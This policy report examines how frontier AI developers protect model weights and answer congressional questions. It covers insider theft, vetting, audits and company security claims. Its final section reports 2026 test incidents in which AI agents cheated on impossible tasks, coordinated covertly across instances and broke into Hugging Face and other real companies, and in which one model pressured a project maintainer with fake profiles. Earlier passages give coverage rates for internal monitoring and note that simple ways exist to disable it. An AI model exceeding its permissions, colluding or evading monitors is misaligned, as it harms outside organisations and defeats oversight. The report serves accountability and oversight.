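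The senators wrote their letter before the August ruling and presented Ding as motivated by Chinese national policy. The case is now better evidence of something more ordinary, an employee who stole to start a company. It is still worrying for developers. Chhabria's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but Ding kept it up for about a year, and a trained spy would presumably do better.

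### Which controls would have stopped him?

The most obvious failure was that Ding could repeatedly upload confidential documents from Google's network to a personal account. Blocking such uploads, or sending an alert after the first few, would probably have ended the theft early. Google may have found this harder than most companies would because the personal account was on its own cloud service, so the uploads went to a familiar destination.

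Logging alone would not have helped. Usable records existed, since prosecutors could later match the dates of the uploads to Ding's dealings with investors, but nobody acted on them in time. A log stops a theft only if a person or a program reads it while the theft is going on. Making the log impossible to alter prevents an administrator from stealing something and then deleting the evidence. The usual method is to send each entry straight to a separate system that the administrator can't edit. Each entry can also include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that deletions can be detected.

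Under least privilege, staff can access only what their current task requires, and only for as long as they need it. Google DeepMind's paper also proposes a dedicated team to monitor who has access and how they use it, so that it can spot anomalies and find access to remove. Limiting access this way would have kept Ding from documents he didn't need for his job, but not from those he did need, and engineers usually need to read about the systems they work on.

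Requiring approval from two people works well for model weights, which staff rarely have to copy, but poorly for documents, which engineers open all day. A company could therefore guard its weights well and still lose its know-how in much the same way Google did.

A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since Ding began stealing three years later. Repeated checks had a better chance, because by 2023 he was acting as chief executive of a company in China while on Google's payroll. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes scaling such checks to the damage a person could do:

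- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists.
- People who use unreleased models or run tests on weapons or hacking would also answer questions about travel, continuing contacts and financial ties abroad.
- The few who can move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to a government security clearance, with continuous monitoring.

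California law complicates the deeper checks. Most frontier developers have their headquarters there. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy of the report. A company looking for foreign spies doesn't want to show a suspected spy what it found. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent such checks. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 lets federal agencies help AI companies vet their staff. The agencies could withhold sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation, but the company would have to trust a judgement it can't inspect.

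Vetting also fails if the person doing the job isn't who they say they are. Gekker and colleagues warn that state-backed groups have used deceptive remote hiring to get inside technology companies, and that ordinary background and identity checks may not catch them. Contractors add to the problem because another company hires them. Developers can require that company to meet their vetting standard, but it is safer to assume that some checks will fail. They can give contractors separate accounts that expire with the job, keep them off systems that hold weights, and monitor those accounts at least as closely as staff accounts. These measures bear directly on the April incident, in which outsiders reached Mythos through a vendor, though they would not have affected Ding, who was an employee.

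### The evidence that China coerces researchers

The letter also relies on an unnamed April 2025 report whose description matches *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Harris and Harris claim that China's Ministry of State Security systematically pressures ethnic Chinese people abroad to collect information. They say the pressure might begin with limits on the health care or careers of relatives in China, then escalate to seizing property, imprisoning family members and threatening people in the United States.

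Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence officers and staff at leading AI companies, but they name almost none of them and blacked out parts of the text. Their most striking claims are the hardest to check. They say the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier developer, relying largely on the judgement of a former defence official. Company insiders told them that state hackers regularly stole the weights of leading models, but no such theft has been publicly confirmed. A former official told them that Chinese students at Berkeley panicked when a power cut stopped them from checking in with their handlers, but the official was recounting someone else's conversation with a dormitory assistant.

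Their account of China's intentions is better supported than their account of what it has achieved. The security company Recorded Future (2025) separately judged that China would almost certainly continue to conduct economic espionage and recruit foreign talent. But neither source shows how many AI researchers China has approached or how many gave in.

Other senators want a stricter policy at the national laboratories, which do much of the government's weapons and energy research. In a letter described by The Washington Times (2026), Tom Cotton, James Risch and several colleagues called for an end to Chinese nationals' access to the laboratories, which had approved access for as many as 3,200 of them. The senators argue that Chinese law obliges all citizens to support the country's intelligence work and that intimidation abroad makes adequate vetting impossible, LatestLY reports.

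The coercion argument is stronger than a general suspicion of foreigners. A background check can't show what an honest researcher would do if police in China arrested her brother next year. But a nationality rule would stop covering her if she became an American citizen, even though her brother would still be in China. Former officials told Harris and Harris that Chinese intelligence selects targets by ethnicity more than by citizenship, and that it also pressures American citizens. A nationality rule would miss those citizens and exclude Chinese nationals with no close family or property in China. Harris and Harris want the government to clear foreign researchers for sensitive work instead of banning them, partly by expanding a programme that already lets national laboratories employ them.

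### What export rules already require

American export law already treats some employees differently by nationality. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A company that would need a licence to send the technology to China therefore needs one to show it to a Chinese engineer in California. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or green-card holders, so it covers fewer people than the senators' question about Chinese nationals.

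Each licence application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials examine for signs that the technology might go elsewhere. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work until the licence arrives. Just Security notes that nationals of some partner countries can use exceptions, but that Chinese nationals have no comparable one. The policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to access technical data about weapons.

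These rules were written for blueprints, which a company can label and lock away, but an unreleased model can produce controlled information in reply to a question, for example when staff test whether it helps with chemical weapons. Just Security therefore recommends that developers log employees' prompts to internal models and the replies, and exclude some foreign staff from weapons tests rather than bar them from the models altogether.

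The June 2026 order against Anthropic went much further, barring even the company's foreign employees from two models. According to reporting cited by Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American developers from frontier models generally, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

### The case against a nationality rule

Federal law generally bars employers from discriminating by race or national origin, and also protects some non-citizens, including refugees, from discrimination by citizenship. Exceptions apply where a law, regulation or government contract requires them. A developer that closed a role to Chinese nationals on its own initiative would therefore take a bigger legal risk than one that followed an export rule. Selecting staff by Chinese ancestry, which would fit the officials' account of whom China targets, would be plainly illegal.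 The senators' question about closed roles is awkward for companies, because they could look careless if they have none, and admitting to any could give evidence to someone suing them for discrimination.

The industry also depends on these researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 still worked at American institutions and ten had left for Chinese companies or universities.

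One of those ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 is among the strongest open-weight models. Losing one researcher can therefore help a competitor more than many thefts would. But most of the 100 stayed despite visa delays and suspicion, so the study doesn't show that careful vetting would drive people out. The greater risk may be that younger researchers never come. Chinese institutions employed 11 percent of the authors sampled from a leading AI conference in 2019 and 28 percent in 2022.

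Individual companies can also lose staff because of public suspicion. The researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat, according to The Lowdown Blog (2025).

Screening for Chinese nationality would miss many insiders. The Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* reports that Anthony Levandowski, who later worked for Uber, was sentenced for stealing self-driving car secrets from Google. His sentence was longer than Ding's. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that an Israeli citizen in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor designs. Chenguang Gong, who took more than 3,600 files from a company that developed missile-detection technology, is a citizen of both China and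 the United States, according to the Justice Department. Export rules would treat him as an American. Just Security notes that China also recruits researchers with no ties to the country. A few court cases can't show which group poses the greatest risk, but they do show that a company can't monitor only Chinese nationals.

Developers can reasonably ask further questions about the few people who can move model weights because of their nationality, as they can because of family, money or undisclosed jobs. But nationality is a poor substitute for controls that apply to everyone. One American who can copy a model unsupervised is more of a danger to the weights than thirty Chinese nationals who can use it but not copy it.

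### AI agents with staff permissions

The senators also asked about AI agents that try to copy out weights or send sensitive information to China. Developers give agents access to code, documents and internal tools to do employees' work, and an agent can misuse that access because it makes a mistake, follows an outsider's hidden instructions or pursues a badly chosen goal. An agent can also help a human thief. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that internal models give insiders tools that can greatly increase the damage they do. If an agent can open everything its user can, a dishonest engineer could use it to find and summarise in an afternoon the kind of material Ding spent months collecting.

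Most insider controls also apply to AI agents. The developer can give each agent its own account instead of its user's, limit it to the files for one task, make its passwords expire when the task ends, and record what the agent did and who told it to. The agent shouldn't be able to edit those records or change its own permissions.

Two-person approval needs more care when AI agents are involved. If one agent requests a copy of the weights and another agent running the same model approves it, the two may share a fault, or the same hidden instruction may fool both. At least one approver should be a person, and for weights probably both. There is also no close equivalent of a background check for agents. Testing an agent before giving it access helps, but the agent may behave differently in a situation the tests didn't cover.

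The senators' headcount question covers only people. A company could truthfully answer that 40 employees have privileged access to its weights while thousands of AI agents work under accounts with the same permissions.

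## What do developers say about their own security, and who can check it?

Senators Grassley and Banks asked nine AI companies in April 2026 whether they could "robustly secure" their model weights and other sensitive insights against Chinese attackers. Anthropic concedes in its published reports that it isn't yet equipped to stop a state service that deliberately targets it, which amounts to a no. None of the other six developers compared below appears to have claimed publicly that it could. Outsiders can check little of what any of the seven says. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which withhold part of it to avoid helping thieves.

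### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic protects its most capable models under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. It first applied the standard to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The critique *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the company's list of attackers at the time, which included criminals, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The list left out state hackers who develop a new attack specifically for Anthropic.

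The same month, Anthropic narrowed its promise to protect against insider threats. Its security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. From 14 May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state, according to Anthropic's policy history (2026).

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, the company promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. Its February 2026 risk report explains who falls outside them. There Anthropic excludes:

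- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new attack methods or recruited insiders;
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which can build new attacks from zero-days;
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights.

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is broad because a footnote defines them by access rather than skill. They include anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore doesn't cover theft by an ordinary engineer with the right permissions, although people in that position could steal a model most easily. Anthropic has controls aimed at them, such as approval by a second employee, but doesn't claim that those controls are enough.

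It is also unclear whether Anthropic still expects to stop untargeted state programmes. In one appendix of the February report, the protections exclude only states that target Anthropic, while another appendix describes them as covering non-state attackers. A committee could ask Anthropic which is right.

Anthropic published another risk report in August. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still excludes state attackers who have new chains of zero-days from its security claims. It says no frontier developer is currently secure against them, though it can speak with authority only about itself. Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder, partly because closing other ways of copying a model's abilities, such as distillation, makes stealing the weights more attractive.

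Earlier versions of the policy contained a stronger promise, to pause development if the company couldn't put the required protections in place in time. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic also turned RAND's SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry, without lowering its existing protections. Anthropic (2026) argued in its announcement that one company might be unable to reach the higher levels alone, and cited RAND's view that SL5 was not currently possible. This argument is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker reason to make SL4 optional.

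Anthropic may have a model that it thinks needs SL4 before its security reaches that level. It recommends roughly SL4 for models that can automate AI research, and considers it plausible that its own models will do so as soon as early 2027. Its roadmap, updated on 19 October, gives 1 July 2027 as the target for completing a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but it has since built a prototype and plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. The policy still requires a delay in one case. If Anthropic has a model that it thinks needs SL4, and the company is clearly ahead of every competitor, it must wait until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

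### What the other six companies claim

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards for a High or Critical model are good enough, with advice from an internal group and oversight by a board committee. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the company for not discussing which attackers it plans to withstand, and noted that it had previously declined to share information about security incidents.

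The stricter rules that OpenAI adopted for GPT-6 Astra also cover the company's other hacking models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists "stronger protection of model weights" among them, but a senator can't tell from that phrase who could still get in. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on managing security risks. In August the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

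The other five companies set out their positions in frameworks published in 2025. xAI made the boldest claim, that its security could keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, but it published little to support this. Microsoft said it would protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders.

Google DeepMind recommended security levels of roughly SL2 for models that could greatly help hackers and SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but it didn't claim to have reached them. SL2 isn't designed to stop a criminal gang that makes a serious effort, so it seems low for a model whose main danger is its skill at hacking. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Amazon mostly described its controls, including Nitro, which is designed to keep Amazon's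 own cloud staff from reading customers' data.

| Company | Attackers it says it can stop | Attackers it excludes | Date of claim | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and insiders without access to weight systems | States that target it, about ten other elite groups, insiders with access | February 2026, similar in August | Vendor breach in April 2026, which exposed the use of models but not weights |
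| OpenAI | None named | None named | April 2025 | Reported break-in to staff messages in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | None named, but recommends SL2 to SL4 depending on the model | None named | September 2025 | Linwei Ding's theft of documents |
| Meta | None named | None named | February 2025 | Leak of an early model in 2023 |
| xAI | Motivated non-state attackers | States, by implication | August 2025 | No public test known |
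| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | States, by implication | February 2025 | Critical government review of a 2023 email breach |
| Amazon | None named | None named | February 2025 | Design review of Nitro in 2023 |

Most of these claims are over a year old, and the outside evidence mostly concerns other systems. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design and found no gaps in Amazon's main claims, but it didn't examine how Amazon guards its own AI models. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, investigated how hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023, and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. No comparable public review covers how any company protects its model weights.

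The evidence on Anthropic and OpenAI is also indirect. In the April 2026 vendor breach, contractors who label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to several models. They could reach Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, although Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions the reported break-in at OpenAI and puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. That rating is one commentator's estimate, not a test result, and companies at SL3 would still be vulnerable to attacks by states.

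Bengio and colleagues also describe security as uneven across the industry. This is a problem even if the best company is well protected, because a thief can try to steal a similar frontier model from the developer with the weakest security.

### Six kinds of answer

When officials ask about security, companies give one or more of these answers:

- *A named control*, such as two-person approval. It shows what the company does, but not how widely or how well.
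- *A certificate.* An outside auditor has checked some systems against a standard.
- *A framework.* The company explains what it will do as its models become more dangerous.
- *A test result.* Someone tried to break in, and the company reports how far they got.
- *A promise*, such as Anthropic's target for July 2027.
- *A refusal on security grounds*, which may be justified but gives officials nothing to check.

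Only a test result is direct evidence that a defence works, and companies publish few test results for the security of their model weights. They name the controls they use much more often. Anthropic's February report lists ten, including a cap on outgoing data, physical security keys, hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts and a rule that only approved software can run on staff computers. RAND recommends several of the same measures. But Anthropic's report doesn't give the size of the data cap. Copying a model could take hours or weeks depending on that figure, so the cap could be a strong defence or a weak one.

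A control can also fail without anyone noticing, so a company that hasn't checked that its controls are working can answer honestly and be wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for all traffic from outside contractors who give feedback on its models. According to the blogger's summary, about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic listed such filters among its safeguards in February 2026, during this period. It later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

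### What certificates leave out

SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP are three of the best-known security assessments for companies that sell software or cloud services. Each shows that a company manages security in an organised way, but none is designed to show whether a particular class of attacker could steal a model.

A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. The company describes the system and its controls, and the auditors compare them with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The auditors mostly inspect records and samples, and don't usually try to break in. If 10 of 1,000 approvals to copy weights were improper and the auditors checked 25 at random, they would miss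 all ten about 78 percent of the time.

Before a company gets an ISO 27001 certificate, auditors check that it identifies its security risks, chooses controls and reviews whether they work. The company decides how much risk it will accept and can leave out controls on the standard's list if it gives a reason. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US government use, is the most demanding of the three. Its High level has traditionally involved more than 400 controls from NIST's catalogue, an independent assessment that includes attempted break-ins, and regular reports after approval. But FedRAMP exists to protect government data, and its approval covers only the service that agencies use. The developer may train its next model on separate machines that the approval doesn't cover.

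A company could therefore hold all three while its strongest unreleased model is stored on a research cluster that no assessor has examined. Officials should ask whether the assessment covered every system that holds weights, what exceptions the auditors found, and whether the committee can read the full report, since companies usually share SOC 2 reports only under a confidentiality agreement. A claim of alignment with a standard also doesn't mean that an auditor has certified the protection. Anthropic, for example, says that it has "attempted to broadly align" its protection of weights with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and a related standard for managing AI.

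### How the frameworks score

Nearly every company's framework mentions protecting model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found this in 11 of the policies it compared. In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed how much such documents commit companies to. They adapted their criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they gave quotations, reasons and suggested improvements so that readers can check the judgement.

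Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median score was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

Stelling and colleagues want each company to set two security thresholds in advance. The first is a level of danger, such as a model's score on hacking tests. The second is the level of protection the company must have once a model reaches the first, such as an outside team's failure to reach the weights under agreed conditions. If the company can't meet the protection threshold, it should pause. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the study that covers such thresholds, was 17 percent. The best practices combined reached only 39 percent, the lowest combined score among the study's four parts. Companies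 also tended to commit to "developing" protections instead of specifying them in advance.

The frameworks were also weak on who checks compliance. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most frameworks didn't make clear who has the final say or a veto. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why.

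The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company would score well for a detailed framework even if it ignored it, and badly for a vague one even if its security were excellent. Anthropic and OpenAI have revised or supplemented their frameworks since they were scored. Officials can use the study to find missing commitments, but not to judge which company's model weights are safest.

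### What companies gain by keeping details secret

Some of what officials want to know would also help attackers. If a company revealed that its backups had no cap on outgoing data, a thief would start there. Without that information, the thief has to search the network, and each step gives the defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should be safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A company's network can't meet that standard, because it always has weak points and they keep changing. But secrecy is a poor defence against the state services the senators asked about, since they can recruit an employee who knows the details. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap partly to keep information from attackers, yet all its full-time employees can read the full version. This lets employees object if the public version is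 misleading, but it may also give a successful spy more information about Anthropic's security plans than Congress has.

Often a company can reveal how much a control covers without revealing how to get around it. Anthropic's August report does this for the system that monitors its models for bad behaviour when they are used internally. According to the blogger's summary, the system reviews 25 percent of the potentially consequential actions that models take through common coding tools, but only 0.2 percent of other internal API traffic in which models use tools. If a model took 100 harmful actions in that other traffic, the system would have about an 18 percent chance of reviewing at least one. Anthropic also admits that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but doesn't describe them. Publishing the percentages shows dishonest employees where checks are rare, but it also lets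 outsiders see a serious gap.

Anthropic discloses less about the security of its weights. The August report withholds caveats on six of the ten controls and doesn't identify the six. A reader can't tell whether two-person approval has a trivial exception or one that lets an administrator copy a model alone.

Publicising a defence can even strengthen it. In October 2024 Anthropic announced plans to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders. A thief who knows this can't be sure a stolen file is real, as long as Anthropic keeps the locations of the fakes secret.

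### Who could check the claims

A classified briefing suits questions such as which systems hold the model weights and what went wrong in the last test. But legislators hear only the company's account, and few of them or their aides could spot what is missing. A briefing is more useful if government security specialists attend and can ask for records afterwards.

A government red team, a group of officials who try to break in with the company's permission, could provide the best evidence about state attackers because intelligence agencies know how those attackers work. The government tests described publicly so far mostly cover what models can do, rather than how well companies protect them. In August, for example, OpenAI said it would work with agencies to test Astra's capabilities, but testing a model's hacking skill doesn't measure how easily someone could steal the model. Companies may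 also hesitate to show their defences to agencies whose work includes breaking into computers, or to an administration that has fought one developer over military uses of its models.

Even if a red team runs a good test and all ten of its independent attempts fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a state that can make many attempts would probably succeed. Testers therefore need to report how they failed as well as how often, because being caught within an hour is much stronger evidence of good security than running out of time.

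Independent auditors can see confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done the most visible work of this kind. One of its staff spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. METR (2026) also used unpublished evidence from Anthropic to review a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of another review, on the risks of models automating research, and explained the differences. None of this work tested how well Anthropic protects its model weights.

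Anthropic's policy sets good terms for a full outside review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and can publish their disagreements, including on whether the redactions were justified. But the policy requires such a review only when a model can automate AI research and the redactions keep readers from judging the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can ask for one at any time. The Trust hasn't done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but doesn't assess whether its protections work.

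Auditors also bring risks. A firm that inspects several developers collects a list of their weaknesses, which a state would want to steal. Its income may depend on the companies it judges, and a developer can restrict what the auditor sees, as Senator Blumenthal suspected OpenAI had done after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic has promised to embed independent evaluators with deeper access than outsiders usually get, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support and fund them.

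A published summary can let everyone else use the auditors' findings. It could state which class of attacker the testers imitated, how long they had, what access they started with, which systems they could try and whether they reached a copy of the weights. It could also give the number of serious flaws they found and the number the company has fixed, and details of each flaw could be published once it is fixed. A senator would learn far more from "A team with an ordinary employee's account spent eight weeks on every system that holds weights and failed to copy them" than from a list of ten controls, and publishing that sentence would reveal very little to a thief. The auditors that the White House wants frontier developers to hire by 31 December could produce such summaries, if their contracts cover weight security and let them publish.

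## What happened when companies were asked about breaches by their own models?

OpenAI and Anthropic have explained in detail how their models broke into other organisations in 2026. They have told Congress much less about how often their models overstep their limits, which authorities the companies informed and whether such breaches could happen again. Some of the most important facts came out only after the companies had replied, when Anthropic searched more of its records and outside researchers found traces of OpenAI's agents on public websites.

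### What the models did

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off and, it believed, no internet access. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords for Hugging Face's live systems.

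Anthropic's incidents began with a mistake in the test setup. Its outside evaluator, Irregular, ran tests on machines that were connected to the internet, although Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three Claude models did next:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data.
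- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used passwords from one of them to get further into a security company.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

On 4 August, the UK's AISI reported that models had also misbehaved in its tests. Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project, according to the letter published by Rep. Greg Casar's office. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions involving real accounts and services. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Some tests need a connection, and the model has to behave properly when it has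 one, so better isolation would not have been enough.

Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### Who noticed, and when the public learned

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who found out |
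|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | Nobody at Anthropic until August |
| April | The earliest of the three other Claude incidents took place | Nobody at Anthropic until July |
| 26 May | OpenAI agents reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team noticed around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity in an OpenAI test | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
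| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI's security staff, who told the software's maker the next day |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stopped the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it | The public |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated an alert and linked its agents to the attack | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
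| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic began notifying the victims | Irregular and two of the three organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed the three incidents | The public |
| 9 September | Anthropic disclosed the January incident | The public |

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to its technical report, Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before OpenAI's alert, which concerned a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected the two when its staff found stolen Hugging Face passwords during that investigation. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to realise that it was responsible.

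Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. An internal team had seen some of this activity in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance.

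OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it paused a number of evaluations after 5 July, so Casar's follow-up letter is not quite right that OpenAI let its evaluations continue after both the June and July warnings. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. The restart may be harder to defend than the June decision to continue, because by 7 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its internal services. Senator Hawley called the decision to keep testing reckless, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

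Anthropic took about three months to notice the April incident and about seven to notice the one in January. It started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the first two victims it reached hadn't noticed anything either.

### What the companies told Congress

Anthropic replied to Casar and Matsui on 24 August, the day of the deadline. OpenAI replied on 31 August, according to Casar, though The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the letter to 2 September. OpenAI referred the members to a conference presentation, a blog post, the review by METR and Redwood Research, and several technical reports.

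The table is based on Casar's follow-up letters of 2 September, which give only his side. His office also posted links to the companies' replies, so readers can check his complaints against them.

| What the members asked for | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A timeline of what happened | Answered, mostly in its technical report | Partly answered |
| Public release of the logs | Left out | Left out |
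| How often internal models exceeded their limits in the past year | Left out | Left out |
| Whether the company had found every incident | Left out | Partly answered |
| The models' risk level under the company's own framework | Left out | Not asked |
| Contact with law enforcement and other authorities | Left out | Partly answered |
| The instructions given to the models | Described but not released | Partly answered |
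| Evidence for the company's explanation of the models' behaviour | Not asked | Experiments described, with few results |
| A commitment to guarantee that it won't happen again | Left out | Left out |

The companies have some good reasons to withhold logs, which may contain stolen passwords, victims' data and working methods of attack. Anthropic said in July that it was withholding most transcripts to protect the affected organisations. But it also promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 case within a week, and it announced the release in its September assessment, about six weeks later. A company can therefore publish at least some records once it has removed the dangerous parts.

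Legal risk may be another reason. State attorneys general wrote in their letter to OpenAI, on the Iowa Attorney General's letterhead, that the company may have broken state and federal law. Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the break-ins could be a federal crime. OpenAI's lawyers would have had reason to limit what the company volunteered to Casar, who could not compel an answer.

The same concern could explain why OpenAI named no authority it had contacted, although a list of agencies and dates would have taken only a few lines. It may have contacted authorities without saying so. Whether the law required it to tell anyone depends on where the incident happened and whether the model was on the market.

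The question about risk levels mattered because in February OpenAI had released a model that it rated High for hacking, without some of the safeguards against misbehaviour that its Preparedness Framework prescribed. According to the letter to OpenAI published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, the company justified this by saying that the model couldn't work on its own for long periods. The July agents, however, ran for days. If OpenAI had given the date and rating for each model involved, outsiders could have checked whether it was following its own rules when the test began.

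Casar also said that in none of its documents had OpenAI confirmed or denied a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. This matters because OpenAI presents better monitoring as one of its main remedies.

### The companies' defence

*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reports that when reporters asked about the later Senate inquiries, OpenAI pointed to its "extensive investigation" and detailed public report. OpenAI's report contains a lot that embarrasses the company, including the warnings it missed. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. The company conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the incident "should never have occurred".

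OpenAI stopped using the internal model behind most of the attack and locked away its weights. It also paused part of the training of models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Under its new rules, software must monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI wants the system to eventually shut down such activity without waiting for a person.

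OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. It also found that the instructions and software around its public products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this kind of test. Both claims come from tests that OpenAI ran afterwards, when it knew what to look for. They also raise the question of why the monitoring was off. A developer has to disable a model's refusals to measure how well it can hack, but can still monitor the model during the test.

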